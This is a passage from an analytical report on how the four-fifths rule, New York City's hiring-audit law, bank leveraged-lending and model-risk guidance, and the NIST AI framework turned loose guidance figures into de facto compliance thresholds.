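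Feldman and his colleagues wrote in their 2015 paper that they used the four-fifths value only for notational convenience. Watkins and Chen concede that it is hard to show that the paper caused what developers did later. Still, the formula became known as "disparate impact" and spread through software.

Much of that software consists of fairness toolkits, packages developers can add to a project to measure how a model treats different groups. Watkins and Chen reviewed seven products in February 2022 and found a suggested 80% threshold in six. Four of the seven were open-source packages with public download counts.

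| Toolkit | Downloads | Treatment of 0.8 in its documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn (Microsoft) | 391,898 | No threshold, and a warning about moving tests from one setting to another |
| AI Fairness 360 (IBM) | 178,736 | Four-fifths line in the tutorials, including one on medical spending |
| Aequitas | 83,750 | Ratios from 0.8 to 1.25 pass, for several other measures as well |
| Audit-AI (pymetrics) | 21,159 | 0.80 presented as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" |

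The upper limit of 1.25 is 1 divided by 0.8, so the test catches a gap in either direction. Aequitas applied the same 0.8 to 1.25 range to false positive rates (how often a model wrongly flags people in each group), although the agencies never proposed a ratio for those. Download counts include repeat and automatic installations, so they overstate the number of users. The tools' makers may also have revised their documentation since 2022.

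People sometimes applied the 80% threshold even when a toolkit left it out. Watkins and Chen found a data scientist who looked for a recommended threshold in Fairlearn, saw none, and used the 80% from AI Fairness 360. A careful toolkit could do little to prevent this, since people who compute a ratio want to know what counts as a good one.

The threshold also moved into credit, where it has even less legal basis. FairPlay AI's Mortgage Fairness Monitor, which measures mortgage lending by county, sorted ratios into below 80%, 80 to 90%, and above 90%. Salesforce showed the four-fifths line in a demonstration of its Einstein product, which had a customer in finance. Regulations B and C, the federal fair-lending rules, do not mention the four-fifths rule as a test of disparate impact. A lender's regulator may ask whether another model would have served the business as well with less discrimination,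 and the ratio cannot show this. In a paper on responsible machine learning, technical staff at the software company H2O.ai acknowledged that it was unclear whether the 80% threshold was relevant to other fairness measures.

### From checking decisions to building models

Courts and agencies use the ratio to decide whether an employer's past decisions need explaining, but a developer can use it beforehand as a goal for the model. In *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, computer scientist Manish Raghavan and law professor Pauline Kim argue that using it this way changes how useful the ratio is. Their criticism covers all tests that compare selection rates between groups, including the significance tests that courts prefer.

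Ordinary training looks for the model that makes the most accurate predictions on the data. To enforce the four-fifths rule, the developer adds a condition that the ratio of selection rates must be at least 0.8. Researchers have devised many ways to do this. Some give the model each applicant's race or sex, which developers avoid in hiring because it may itself be illegal discrimination. Others use those characteristics only to choose among possible models, and Raghavan and Kim write that such methods were not yet widely used in practice.

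*Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), by Raghavan, Solon Barocas, Jon Kleinberg and Karen Levy, examined the public claims of 18 companies selling hiring assessments. Raghavan and Kim draw on that study and others to describe the usual routine. The developer builds a model, compares selection rates across groups, removes the data that contribute most to any large difference, rebuilds the model, and repeats until it passes. Firms present this as a good-faith effort to avoid discrimination, and it may well be one, but it also makes it harder for a rejected applicant to get past the first step of a lawsuit. The 2020 study relied on what companies chose to disclose and predates the use of large language models in hiring.

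Psychologists who design employment tests have also long checked the four-fifths ratio before releasing a test. According to Raghavan and Kim, the psychologist sees several versions and weighs validity against adverse impact, while optimising software makes that trade-off by a formula fixed in advance. The developer may never learn which alternatives the software rejected, or that the chosen model relies heavily on something undesirable, such as where a candidate went to college.

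The hiring company pymetrics, which scored applicants on short online games, went further than most vendors by letting outsiders examine its code. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), which Christo Wilson and colleagues at Northeastern University wrote with pymetrics employees, reports that the software carried out the four-fifths test as the company had claimed. Pymetrics paid for the audit, which did not examine whether the games predicted job performance. The audit was useful for checking the company's claim about its test, but it provided only weak evidence that the test was a good one.

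### What a ratio of exactly 0.80 can hide

Suppose a vendor builds a model to choose applicants for interview and tests it on 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The most accurate version advances 500 men and 340 women, so the selection rate for women is 0.68 times the rate for men. The vendor then has the training software search for the most accurate model with a ratio of at least 0.80. The new model advances 500 men and 400 women, exactly the minimum. Searches like this tend to stop there because moving closer to equal rates would lower measured accuracy, and the vendor has required nothing above 0.80.

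The vendor can now advertise compliance with the four-fifths rule, since the ratio is exactly 0.8 and the 1978 text flags only ratios below that. (Feldman's formula, which uses "less than or equal to", would flag it.) But the gap between the two groups is about 4.5 times its standard error, and a court that followed *Jones v. City of Boston* would probably accept that as enough for the first step of a disparate-impact case.

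The ratio also doesn't measure whether the model picks the right people. Suppose 400 of the men and 400 of the women would do the job well, and the model advances 320 of those men but 200 of those women. A capable man has an 80% chance of an interview, and a capable woman has a 50% chance. The ratio would still be 0.80 if the model had advanced 320 of the capable women and 80 other women. A program that picked half of each group at random would have a perfect ratio of 1.00.

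Validity is the easiest of these things for the vendor to check, because its training data record how past employees performed. After launch, nobody can measure validity fully, since an employer never finds out how the people it rejected would have performed. Raghavan and Kim's strongest practical point is that a vendor relying on the four-fifths ratio before launch ignores information that will be unavailable later.

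Differences within groups can disappear as well. Suppose each sex in the test data is half Black and half white, and the model advances these numbers out of 500 in each group:

| Group | Advanced | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 260 | 52% |
| White men | 240 | 48% |
| White women | 240 | 48% |
| Black women | 160 | 32% |

Women advance at 0.80 times the rate of men, and Black applicants at 0.88 times the rate of white applicants. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, although Black women advance at only 0.62 times the rate of Black men.

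The vendor also chooses whom to test. It could have kept the original model and added 200 well-qualified women to the test data. If the model advanced 140 of them, the women's total would be 480 out of 1,200, or 40%, and the ratio would rise from 0.68 to 0.80. This can happen without dishonesty, because a vendor has to guess who will apply and may guess too optimistically. Some tools have no obvious comparison group. If software searches a platform's profiles and recommends ten people to a recruiter, the comparison group could be everyone on the platform, everyone in the industry, or everyone with the right qualifications, and the ratio will differ for each.

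The ratio can then change with live applicants. For example, a model might advance 70% of people with five years' experience and 20% of everyone else. In the test data, 60% of the men and 40% of the women have that experience, so the model advances 50% of the men and 40% of the women, a ratio of 0.80. At one customer, the men's share is the same, but only 30% of the women who apply have the experience. The women's rate falls to 35% and the ratio to 0.70, although the model's decision rule has not changed.

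The customer's cut-off matters too. If men's and women's scores both follow a bell curve and the women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower, a cut-off that half the men pass gives a ratio of 0.80. A customer that interviews only the top tenth of applicants would get a ratio of about 0.64. Even a customer whose applicants and cut-off match the test data has roughly an even chance of falling below 0.80, however many people apply, because the vendor set the true ratio at 0.80.

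All this assumes that the software makes a yes-or-no decision or gives a score. Some hiring tools now write free-text descriptions of candidates, and Raghavan and Kim say comparing selection rates is a poor way to detect bias in those.

### New York's audits

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) was the first law to require audits of commercial hiring software. It bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates unless an independent auditor has examined the tool within the past year and the employer has posted a summary of the results. Employers must also notify candidates who live in the city. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection filled in the details with a legislative rule in 2023, so both the statute and the rule are binding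 law rather than guidance.

New York City's rule on automated hiring tools requires auditors to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic category, and each combination of the two. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor finds the median score for all applicants, works out what share of each group scored above it, and divides that share by the highest group's share. The city's consumer protection department described its calculations as consistent with the federal Uniform Guidelines, but the rule contains no 0.8 threshold, and it lets employers keep using a tool whatever its ratio. The department's sample audit of a "culture fit" score reports a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women.

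That sample also shows why the missing caveats matter. The 0.33 ratio comes from 3 of 12 Asian women scoring above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men. The federal text warns against relying on numbers that small. The city's rule lets an auditor leave out a category that makes up less than 2% of the data but does not require a significance test of the ratios.

Using the median can also make a tool look better than it is in practice. In the bell-curve example above, with equal numbers of men and women, the city's formula gives a ratio of about 0.82. The employer that interviews only the top tenth could publish that figure in its audit, even though the ratio among the people it chose would be 0.64.

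*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that auditors have a lot of freedom. The rules let them decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, and let them exclude some historical data if they disclose the choice. Employers have even more freedom, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's definition, a score counts if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore use the same software on the same kind of applicant, and only one may need an audit.

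### What employers published

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) checked compliance with the law a few months after enforcement began in July 2023. They had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job-seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York at the time, 14 had posted an audit.

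An outsider cannot work out the rate of lawbreaking from these figures, because an employer with no audit might use no such software, might have decided that the law did not cover its software, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". When they emailed the employers to check their findings, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them.

The reports that employers did publish were very favourable. Without duplicates, the 18 reports contained 13 distinct audits with 386 impact ratios, of which only nine were below 0.8. Auditors had left out about a fifth of the possible ratios because the groups were too small, and most of the omitted ratios were for Indigenous groups.

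Wright and colleagues think it more likely that employers withheld bad results than that the software on the market is mostly fair by this measure. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many of the tools they had seen, perhaps most, fell below four-fifths, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Before the students began looking, one employer had taken down an audit with ratios below 0.8 for two groups. Employers have a reason to withhold such results, since a published ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant sue, while the city's fine is small. The interviews cover only the auditors' own clients, so they cannot establish how common withholding is, and the study could not rule out that employers had stopped using the tools that failed.

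The published ratios are a poor guide to the actual ratios. The pattern resembles the bunching that appears when people adjust their practice to meet a figure, but an employer can produce it by choosing what to post, without changing a model.

Auditors supplied the pass mark that the city had left out. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, wrote that the law "relies on an established metric, the 80/20 rule" to decide whether a model performs acceptably, and complained that nobody enforces it. Their company, Eticas.ai, sells software for these audits, so the mistake came from people who work with the law professionally. Most of the auditors interviewed for the companion study also mentioned the four-fifths figure. They thought it a flawed target but felt obliged to address it because their clients wanted to know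 where they stood. Even Wright and colleagues, who explain carefully that the rule is only a convention, write at one point that federal law "does set a floor" through it.

The city did little to correct any of this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the department had reviewed 32 companies and found one instance of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential instances. Three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the 32 companies came from published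 lists compiled by Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union. These companies had all already posted something, so the review could not reveal much about companies that had posted nothing.

The 17 potential problems involved matters such as audit quality, auditor independence, the data and how employers posted results. None could have been a low ratio, because the law allows one. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. But it refused to set up a process for finding violators without a complaint, the change that would matter most if employers are hiding bad audits.

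### The warning that the EEOC withdrew

In May 2023, two months before New York City began enforcing its law, the EEOC issued guidance on how Title VII applies to hiring software. It was the agency's most direct response to developers who had coded the four-fifths ratio into their tools as if it were the law. The guidance repeated that the ratio was a rule of thumb and warned that it was not always appropriate, particularly as a substitute for a test of statistical significance. It encouraged employers to ask vendors which of the two they had used, and said employers could still be liable if a vendor's assurances were wrong.

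The EEOC withdrew the document in January 2025, the month President Trump returned to office, although neither Title VII nor the case law on the ratio had changed. Employers buying software lost the clearest official explanation of why meeting a vendor's 0.8 threshold was not enough, while vendors and toolkits kept the threshold. If the EEOC also rescinds the 1978 Uniform Guidelines, as it plans to, the city's statement that its formula matches them will refer to a provision the EEOC no longer has.

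### The case for keeping a simple test

Raghavan and Kim do not conclude that developers should abandon the ratio, because they see an advantage in its not depending on accuracy. Measures of accuracy compare a model's predictions with recorded outcomes, such as performance reviews or past hiring decisions. If the managers who produced those records discriminated, a model can reproduce their discrimination and look accurate for every group. The ratio is calculated without those records, so it can expose a gap that the accuracy measures would treat as correct.

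A parity test can also push developers to search for fairer models. Researchers have found that models trained for the same task may be about equally accurate yet select very different proportions of each group. A vendor with no reason to compare selection rates may ship the first model it builds. In that case, pressure to raise the ratio of selection rates leads to a fairer model with almost no loss of accuracy, the opposite of what the Justice Department's 2026 opinion predicted employers would do.

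The impact ratio is also practical, because anyone can compute it while a tool is in use, without knowing who would have been a good employee. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino accept that this explains the city's choice, though they consider the ratio misleading on its own. If every auditor chose a different measure, job-seekers and regulators could not compare the results, and each vendor would presumably pick the measure that made it look best.

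Raghavan and Kim would therefore keep the ratio and add three measures before a tool goes on sale. The first is predictive validity, or how well the model's predictions match actual outcomes. The second is whether that accuracy differs between groups, which would have revealed the problem with the model that found 80% of the capable men but only 50% of the capable women. The third is calibration, or whether people with the same score do equally well regardless of group. All three depend on the recorded outcomes, so they work best alongside a test that doesn't use them.

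The harder disagreement is about whether the test should have a pass mark. Wright and colleagues suggest that a better law could set a minimum ratio, "even if that floor is fundamentally arbitrary and blunt". They blame much of the missing data on the city asking employers to publish a figure that can only hurt them, and they note that no federal body has offered a safe harbor for publishing it. Raghavan and Kim argue that passing an audit should never protect a firm from later claims, because if it did, firms would choose test data that let them pass.

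Both worries are reasonable, and each proposal makes the other problem worse. A floor with legal protection would reward the vendor in the worked example, who reached 0.80 by adding 200 women to a spreadsheet, while a floor without protection would still give employers a reason to keep bad results to themselves. The floor with protection looks riskier, at least while vendors supply much of the data, because it would turn a common belief about 0.8 into law.

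Some improvements do not depend on settling that question. Wright and colleagues propose that employers file audits in a standard format in one public repository. They also propose that the law cover tools based on what they do, so that an employer could not avoid it by describing its hiring process differently. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino want audits to use data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York. They also propose that regulators pick a small share of audited systems at random and run them again with the developers and auditors present. If a vendor had tuned its model to a flattering data set, regulators might then test it on a different one.

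## US bank supervisors' guidance on loans and on models

US bank supervisors did much to harden their own guidance, whereas software developers turned the four-fifths ratio into a pass mark with little help from the officials who wrote it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) supervise banks at the federal level. Their examiners return year after year, and a bank in that position rarely argues that a document was only guidance, for reasons Parrillo's interviewees explained. In 2013 the three agencies issued guidance on risky corporate loans that included a figure for the level of debt that raised concern. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the OCC had issued guidance on checking statistical models, which banks also applied to machine learning. The model guidance had no comparable figure, but its procedures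 came to be treated as fixed requirements.

### Six times earnings

A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that carries a lot of debt for its cash flow. Companies use these loans to pay for mergers, buyouts and expansions, and the banks that arrange them often sell them to investors. In 2012 the agencies reported tremendous growth in leveraged lending and weaker contract terms for lenders. In March 2013 they replaced their 2001 guidance with a more detailed text. *Comptroller of the Currency and FDIC withdraw from Interagency Leveraged Lending Guidance*, by the law firm White & Case, contrasts the specific tests in the 2013 guidance with the general principles that supervisors usually offer.

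The best-known test used the ratio of a company's total debt to its EBITDA (annual earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization). The agencies wrote that debt above six times EBITDA "raises concerns for most industries". They also generally expected a borrower to be able to repay all its senior secured debt (the debt with first claim on its assets), or at least half its total debt, within five to seven years. If a borrower could not, and had no other financial support, examiners might grade even a new loan "non-pass", the label for loans with weaknesses.

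Suppose a company has EBITDA of $100 million a year and owes $600 million at 7% interest. Repaying half the debt in seven years takes about $43 million a year, and interest in the first year is another $42 million, which leaves $15 million for taxes and new equipment. If the company owed $700 million, the two payments would total $99 million and leave almost nothing. Six times EBITDA was therefore a sensible point at which to start asking questions. But at 4% interest, the payments on $700 million would total only $78 million, less than the payments on $600 million at 7%. The right limit depends on interest rates and on how much a business has to invest, which is presumably why the agencies wrote "most industries".

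Borrowers and lenders can also change the ratio without changing the debt, because calculating EBITDA involves some judgement. A company with $650 million of debt and $100 million of EBITDA has a ratio of 6.5. If its bank agrees to count $10 million of expected merger savings towards EBITDA, the ratio falls to 5.9.

### When banks cut back

Bankers sometimes regarded the tests as bright lines, according to White & Case. A bank that made a loan below the standard risked criticism from examiners and possibly a lower overall rating, even if it planned to sell the loan. White & Case also mentions reports that examiners told banks to treat the guidance as binding and issued formal warnings, called "matters requiring attention", over departures from it. The firm bases this on remarks by Representative Blaine Luetkemeyer, a critic of the guidance, at a 2018 House hearing, so the evidence is second-hand.

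Lending data are more persuasive. In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) studied leveraged lending by banks and nonbanks and found that the guidance mainly affected large, closely supervised banks, and only after supervisors issued important clarifications. The agencies published FAQs in November 2014, about 20 months after the guidance. In *Prudential Policies and Their Impact on Credit in the United States*, Calem, Correa and Lee used data that supervisors collect on large loans shared among several lenders to examine what changed after that date. They found that the share of speculative-grade term loans, which go to companies with low credit ratings, fell notably at regulated banks.

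The guidance had the same legal status before and after November 2014, but afterward banks knew more precisely what examiners would object to. Every bank could read the same text, yet the effect was largest at closely supervised banks, which also points to examination as a cause. Weaker demand for loans from companies could have caused some of the decline, but it would not explain why nonbank lenders were gaining business at the same time.

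Kim and colleagues found that the guidance set off this move to nonbanks, which do not answer to bank examiners. They did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies, but nonbanks did borrow more from banks after the guidance, possibly to finance their own leveraged lending. A bank that refuses to lend $700 million to a heavily indebted company may lend to a fund that makes the same loan. The bank then has fewer loans above six times earnings on its books but still bears some of the risk indirectly. The agencies wanted to protect the financial system as well as individual banks, but they could not tell from the six-times figure whether they had.

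The guidance was only one reason lending moved. In the speech *When regulation reshapes markets*, Michelle Bowman (2026), the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said that banks' share of corporate lending had fallen from 48% in 2015 to 29% in 2025, and that bank lending to nonbank financial firms had grown faster over the past decade than any other category of bank loan. She blamed excessive requirements, especially capital rules that treat a loan to a private credit fund more favorably than a loan to a creditworthy company. She did not mention the 2013 guidance.

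### A "rule" for one purpose

In 2017 Senator Pat Toomey asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, whether the guidance was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That 1996 law requires agencies to send each new rule to Congress and the GAO before it takes effect, and gives Congress a fast way to overturn it. The agencies had not sent the guidance, and they told the GAO that it was not a rule because it was not binding.

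The GAO answered on October 19, 2017, in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act to Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending*. It agreed that the guidance was a general statement of policy that set no "binding norm." But it concluded that the guidance was still a rule under the Congressional Review Act, because the Act borrows the Administrative Procedure Act's definition, which is broad enough to include such statements. The GAO did not find that the guidance was a legislative rule or that the agencies should have sought public comment. It relied on the guidance and the agencies' account of it and did not investigate what examiners were doing, whereas the judges in *Appalachian Power* had looked at how officials used a document in practice.

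The decision hurt the agencies because they had skipped sending the guidance to Congress. According to the LSTA (2017), the trade association for the corporate loan market, Luetkemeyer wrote to the agencies on November 2 that the guidance was not in effect and that examiners should not base warnings on it. In early 2018 the Federal Reserve's chair, Jerome Powell, told Congress that the guidance was not binding. Joseph Otting, then head of the OCC, told bankers that they could make leveraged loans if they had the capital and management to do so safely.

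In September 2018 the three agencies and two others issued a joint statement on supervisory guidance in general. They wrote that they do not take enforcement actions based on guidance and that examiners would not criticize a bank for "violating" it. They also intended to limit numerical thresholds in guidance, and any that remained would be "exemplary only and not suggestive of requirements". Because the statement was only guidance, two industry groups, the Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association, petitioned for something firmer. In 2021 the agencies put the statement into formal rules that bind them. A bank that is willing to challenge its examiner can now object that the examiner broke the agency's own rule by citing guidance as if it were law.

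The OCC and the FDIC rescinded the leveraged lending guidance and its FAQs on December 5, 2025, eight years after the GAO's decision. They had never sent the guidance to Congress. In their joint release (OCC, 2025), the agencies called it overly restrictive and blamed it for a significant loss of market share to nonbanks. The release gave no figures, but the studies also found that market share moved to nonbanks. The Federal Reserve did not join the rescission, but White & Case noted reports that it was likely to follow.

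The two agencies replaced the guidance with eight general principles, none of which contains a number. Each bank is to define leveraged loans for itself and set its own risk limits, and underwriters should consider whether a borrower can reduce its debt "over a reasonable period". The agencies also promised to seek public comment before issuing more guidance on leveraged lending. Banks may well keep six times earnings as an internal limit, because many of their credit policies date from the years when examiners asked about it.

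### How procedures for checking models hardened

Banks use models to estimate things such as how likely a borrower is to default or how much money a portfolio could lose. A model can be wrong, or people can use a good model for a purpose it does not suit. Supervisors call the resulting danger model risk. On April 4, 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance on managing it as a supervisory letter, SR 11-7, and the OCC issued the same text as a bulletin. The FDIC adopted it in 2017. Banks were to do four main things:

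- Keep an inventory of their models, with enough information to understand the risks of each.
- Have people who were independent of a model's developers validate it.
- Subject models to "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts with the incentives, competence and influence to get a model changed.
- Document how each model worked, what its limits were and what reviewers had found.

Validation had three parts. If a machine-learning model predicts that 2% of a group of borrowers will default, validators first examine its conceptual soundness, including the choice of data and the underlying assumptions. They then compare predictions with outcomes and ask for an explanation if 4% default. After that they keep monitoring the model, because customers and markets change. Machine learning makes conceptual soundness harder to judge, since the developer does not write out the relationship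 between inputs and prediction. Validators may have to rely more on comparisons with other models and on techniques for estimating which inputs mattered.

According to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), SR 11-7 led banks to spend substantially on periodic validation, documentation and separate model-risk departments. Orrick also reports that industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying the guidance more prescriptively than intended, especially at community banks.

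Annual validation is the clearest example. In the 2011 text, supervisors asked banks to review each model at least once a year, but the review could just confirm that earlier validation work was still good enough. In 2025 the OCC sent community banks a bulletin to correct a stricter reading. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) quotes the bulletin as saying that the agency's guidance "does not, and should not be interpreted to, require community banks" to validate models annually. The OCC probably wrote this because some banks or examiners believed the guidance did require it.

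Orrick and the agencies both had reasons to emphasize the problem. Orrick advises banks, and the agencies were loosening supervision when they called the old guidance too rigid. Neither reported how often examiners had faulted a bank over SR 11-7. Some of the rigidity was probably useful. A fixed date for checking a model forces a busy bank to do it, and having a separate department do the check makes it harder for developers to approve their own work.

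### What replaced SR 11-7

On April 17, 2026 the three agencies replaced SR 11-7 with a shorter text, which the Federal Reserve numbered SR 26-2. They wrote it mostly as a description of "sound practice" and hardly used the word "should". Comparing the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) with Orrick's account of the earlier version shows how much they loosened:

| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
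|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Includes methods that apply mathematical theories | Complex methods only, excluding simple spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules |
| Independence of validators | Detailed treatment of reporting lines, pay and authority | Rigor of the review matters more than organizational structure |
| Effective challenge | Incentives, competence and influence | Expertise, independence and standing in the organization |
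| Governance | Listed duties for boards and auditors, with annual policy reviews | Clear roles, accountability and policies |

A bank now decides how closely to check a model by considering its inherent risk and its materiality. Inherent risk depends on factors such as the model's complexity and the quality of its data. Materiality depends on how much business relies on the model and what the bank uses it for. The bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch its performance. An error in a model that prices every mortgage could cost far more than an error in one that forecasts branch visits, so banks have reason to check the pricing model more closely.

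The agencies also rescinded a 2021 statement about models that detect money laundering. According to Orrick, the statement had clarified points about duplicate testing and flexibility for rapid updates, which no stand-alone guidance now addresses. The EEOC similarly withdrew its warning about the four-fifths rule, but the bank supervisors also replaced the main text.

The agencies promised that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they cite the 2021 rules and reserve the power to act if a bank breaks the law or if poor control of its models leads to "unsafe or unsound practices". The FDIC's summary, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), adds one word to the promise, so that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism.

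The footnote matters because "unsafe or unsound" is a broad standard. Suppose a bank uses a model that only its developers have checked to decide how much to set aside for bad loans. An examiner cannot fault the bank for ignoring SR 26-2, but can conclude that basing reserves on an untested estimate is unsafe. The bank's easiest defense is to produce a validation report, a list of its models and records of who challenged them, which are the practices in the guidance. A cautious bank will therefore probably keep most of its old routine. Following the guidance is not a safe harbor, because a bank can have all the paperwork and still use a bad model.

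A change in how examiners work may give banks more room to depart from the guidance than the promise does. On August 27, 2026, the OCC and the FDIC finalized standards that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they may look (Sanneh 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). According to Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks*, the agencies wanted to move attention away from process and documentation, which make up much of model risk management. In Parrillo's arithmetic, the new standards lower *p*, the chance that departing from the guidance leads to a case.

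In October the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee urged regulators to scrap such limits on bank examiners, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to keep up with AI, according to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*. A bank that dismantled its validation department now might have to rebuild it under different regulators, which is another reason to expect banks to move slowly.

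### Whether $30 billion will become a line

The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be "most relevant" to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. The earlier figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The guidance does not explain why the agencies chose $30 billion, though it associates smaller banks with traditional community banking. The agencies said the guidance may also be relevant to a smaller bank with unusual activities or many complex models.

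The agencies described this passage differently on the day they issued it. The OCC told its banks that the guidance applied to all community banks, subject to the limits in the text. The FDIC told its banks that the guidance "generally does not apply" to models at banks with $30 billion or less in assets, unless they have significant exposure to model risk. Both versions keep the exception, but "does not apply" is much easier to remember as a cut-off than "most relevant".

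The main danger would be at banks below the asset threshold. A $20 billion bank that uses machine learning for nearly all its lending decisions might stop having outsiders check the models because it believes the guidance is for larger banks, and its examiner might believe the same. Growing from $29 billion to $31 billion should add little to a bank's burden if the agencies keep their promise about criticism, so banks have less reason to stay under the threshold than they would if it were set by statute.

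The leveraged lending figure had caveats too, and it seems to have changed banks' behaviour only after supervisors clarified how they would apply it. The $30 billion figure would probably harden in the same way if examiners began using it to decide which banks to ask for validation reports, or if the agencies published FAQs that used it to determine whether the guidance applies.

### The AI systems that SR 26-2 leaves out

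Another footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI, meaning systems that can act with some autonomy, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The principles in SR 26-2 still apply to other AI models, such as a machine-learning credit score. The agencies wrote only that a bank's own risk management and governance should determine the controls for the excluded systems. They planned to ask the public for information about banks' use of AI. Orrick advised banks to decide how they would manage these systems and to rely on their broader risk practices in the meantime.

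Regulators had begun asking banks about AI during routine examinations, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026), which cited a Reuters report of June 12. By October, regulators were stepping up efforts to contain the risks, according to six people familiar with the matter cited in *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). A bank questioned this way has no agreed text to follow, but it can learn from the questions what its examiner expects. The questions become a kind of guidance that other banks and the public cannot see.

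In September 2026 the umbrella group for state bank supervisors published the questions, documents and risk tiers that state examiners may use for AI, as Pape (2026) reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*. State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so this material may reach more institutions than anything the OCC issues, although it mostly doesn't cover the largest banks. Meanwhile, state attorneys general were pressing Congress for a more active approach than the federal agencies were taking, according to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026).

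The OCC followed on November 4 with a framework for its own examiners, announced in the bulletin *Super Intelligence* (2026). The title uses the Trump administration's new name for AI. The OCC (2026) explains that the framework is more applicable to generative and agentic systems because the principles in SR 26-2 already cover the rest. The framework has sixteen components under six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. The OCC suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple agent that can start payments may be more dangerous than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts.

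The OCC tried to keep the framework from becoming a requirement. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no enforceable standards and that the OCC told banks it did not expect them to use it to assess themselves. Examiners should not treat AI as a separate category of risk, and banks need not set a separate limit for it. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly. This should make it less likely that a version stays in use after its evidence is out of date, though a bank that wants to please its examiner may still follow each new version.

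Any bank can read the OCC's framework before an examination, and its components will look familiar to staff who worked under SR 11-7. They include testing, documentation, independent challenge and "Model Risk Management Extensions". The simplest way to prepare is to extend the old routines to chatbots and agents and file the results under the OCC's headings. Less than three weeks after the framework's release, *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* (Jaeger, 2026) described it to compliance officers as a playbook for examiners. No study has yet looked at how banks are using it. The illustrative risk tiers at the end seem the most likely part to harden into compliance targets, because a compliance officer with hundreds of AI tools to sort needs categories, and the examiner will have these at hand.

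## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework as a defence in state law

Bank supervisors hardened their guidance through years of examinations, whereas legislators in Colorado and Texas used statutes to give legal weight to a voluntary framework for managing the risks of AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the US Commerce Department that develops technical standards, released the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. NIST does not regulate AI companies, so the framework is not guidance in the usual sense, because it does not interpret any law that NIST enforces.

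### A framework with no pass mark

According to the summary of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* (2023), the framework is voluntary and meant for organisations of any size in any sector, which can apply it to varying degrees. It has four functions:

- Govern: set policies and responsibilities for AI across the organisation.
- Map: work out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong.
- Measure: test for those risks and track them.
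- Manage: decide which risks to deal with first, and act on them.

NIST divides the functions into 72 subcategories. Under one of them, the organisation is meant to evaluate fairness and bias and document the results. NIST does not state how large a gap between groups is too large or how much risk of any kind is acceptable, and the same limits would not make sense for both a hospital and a video game studio.

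In July 2024 NIST added a profile for generative AI. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the profile as helping organisations identify the risks specific to these systems and proposing actions they can fit to their own goals. The profile covers twelve risks, including false statements that a model presents confidently, and it has no pass mark either.

### Three uses of one text in Colorado

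Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered "high-risk" AI systems, those that make or are a substantial factor in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. Developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) had to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the software. Legislators brought in the NIST framework in three ways, each with a different legal force.

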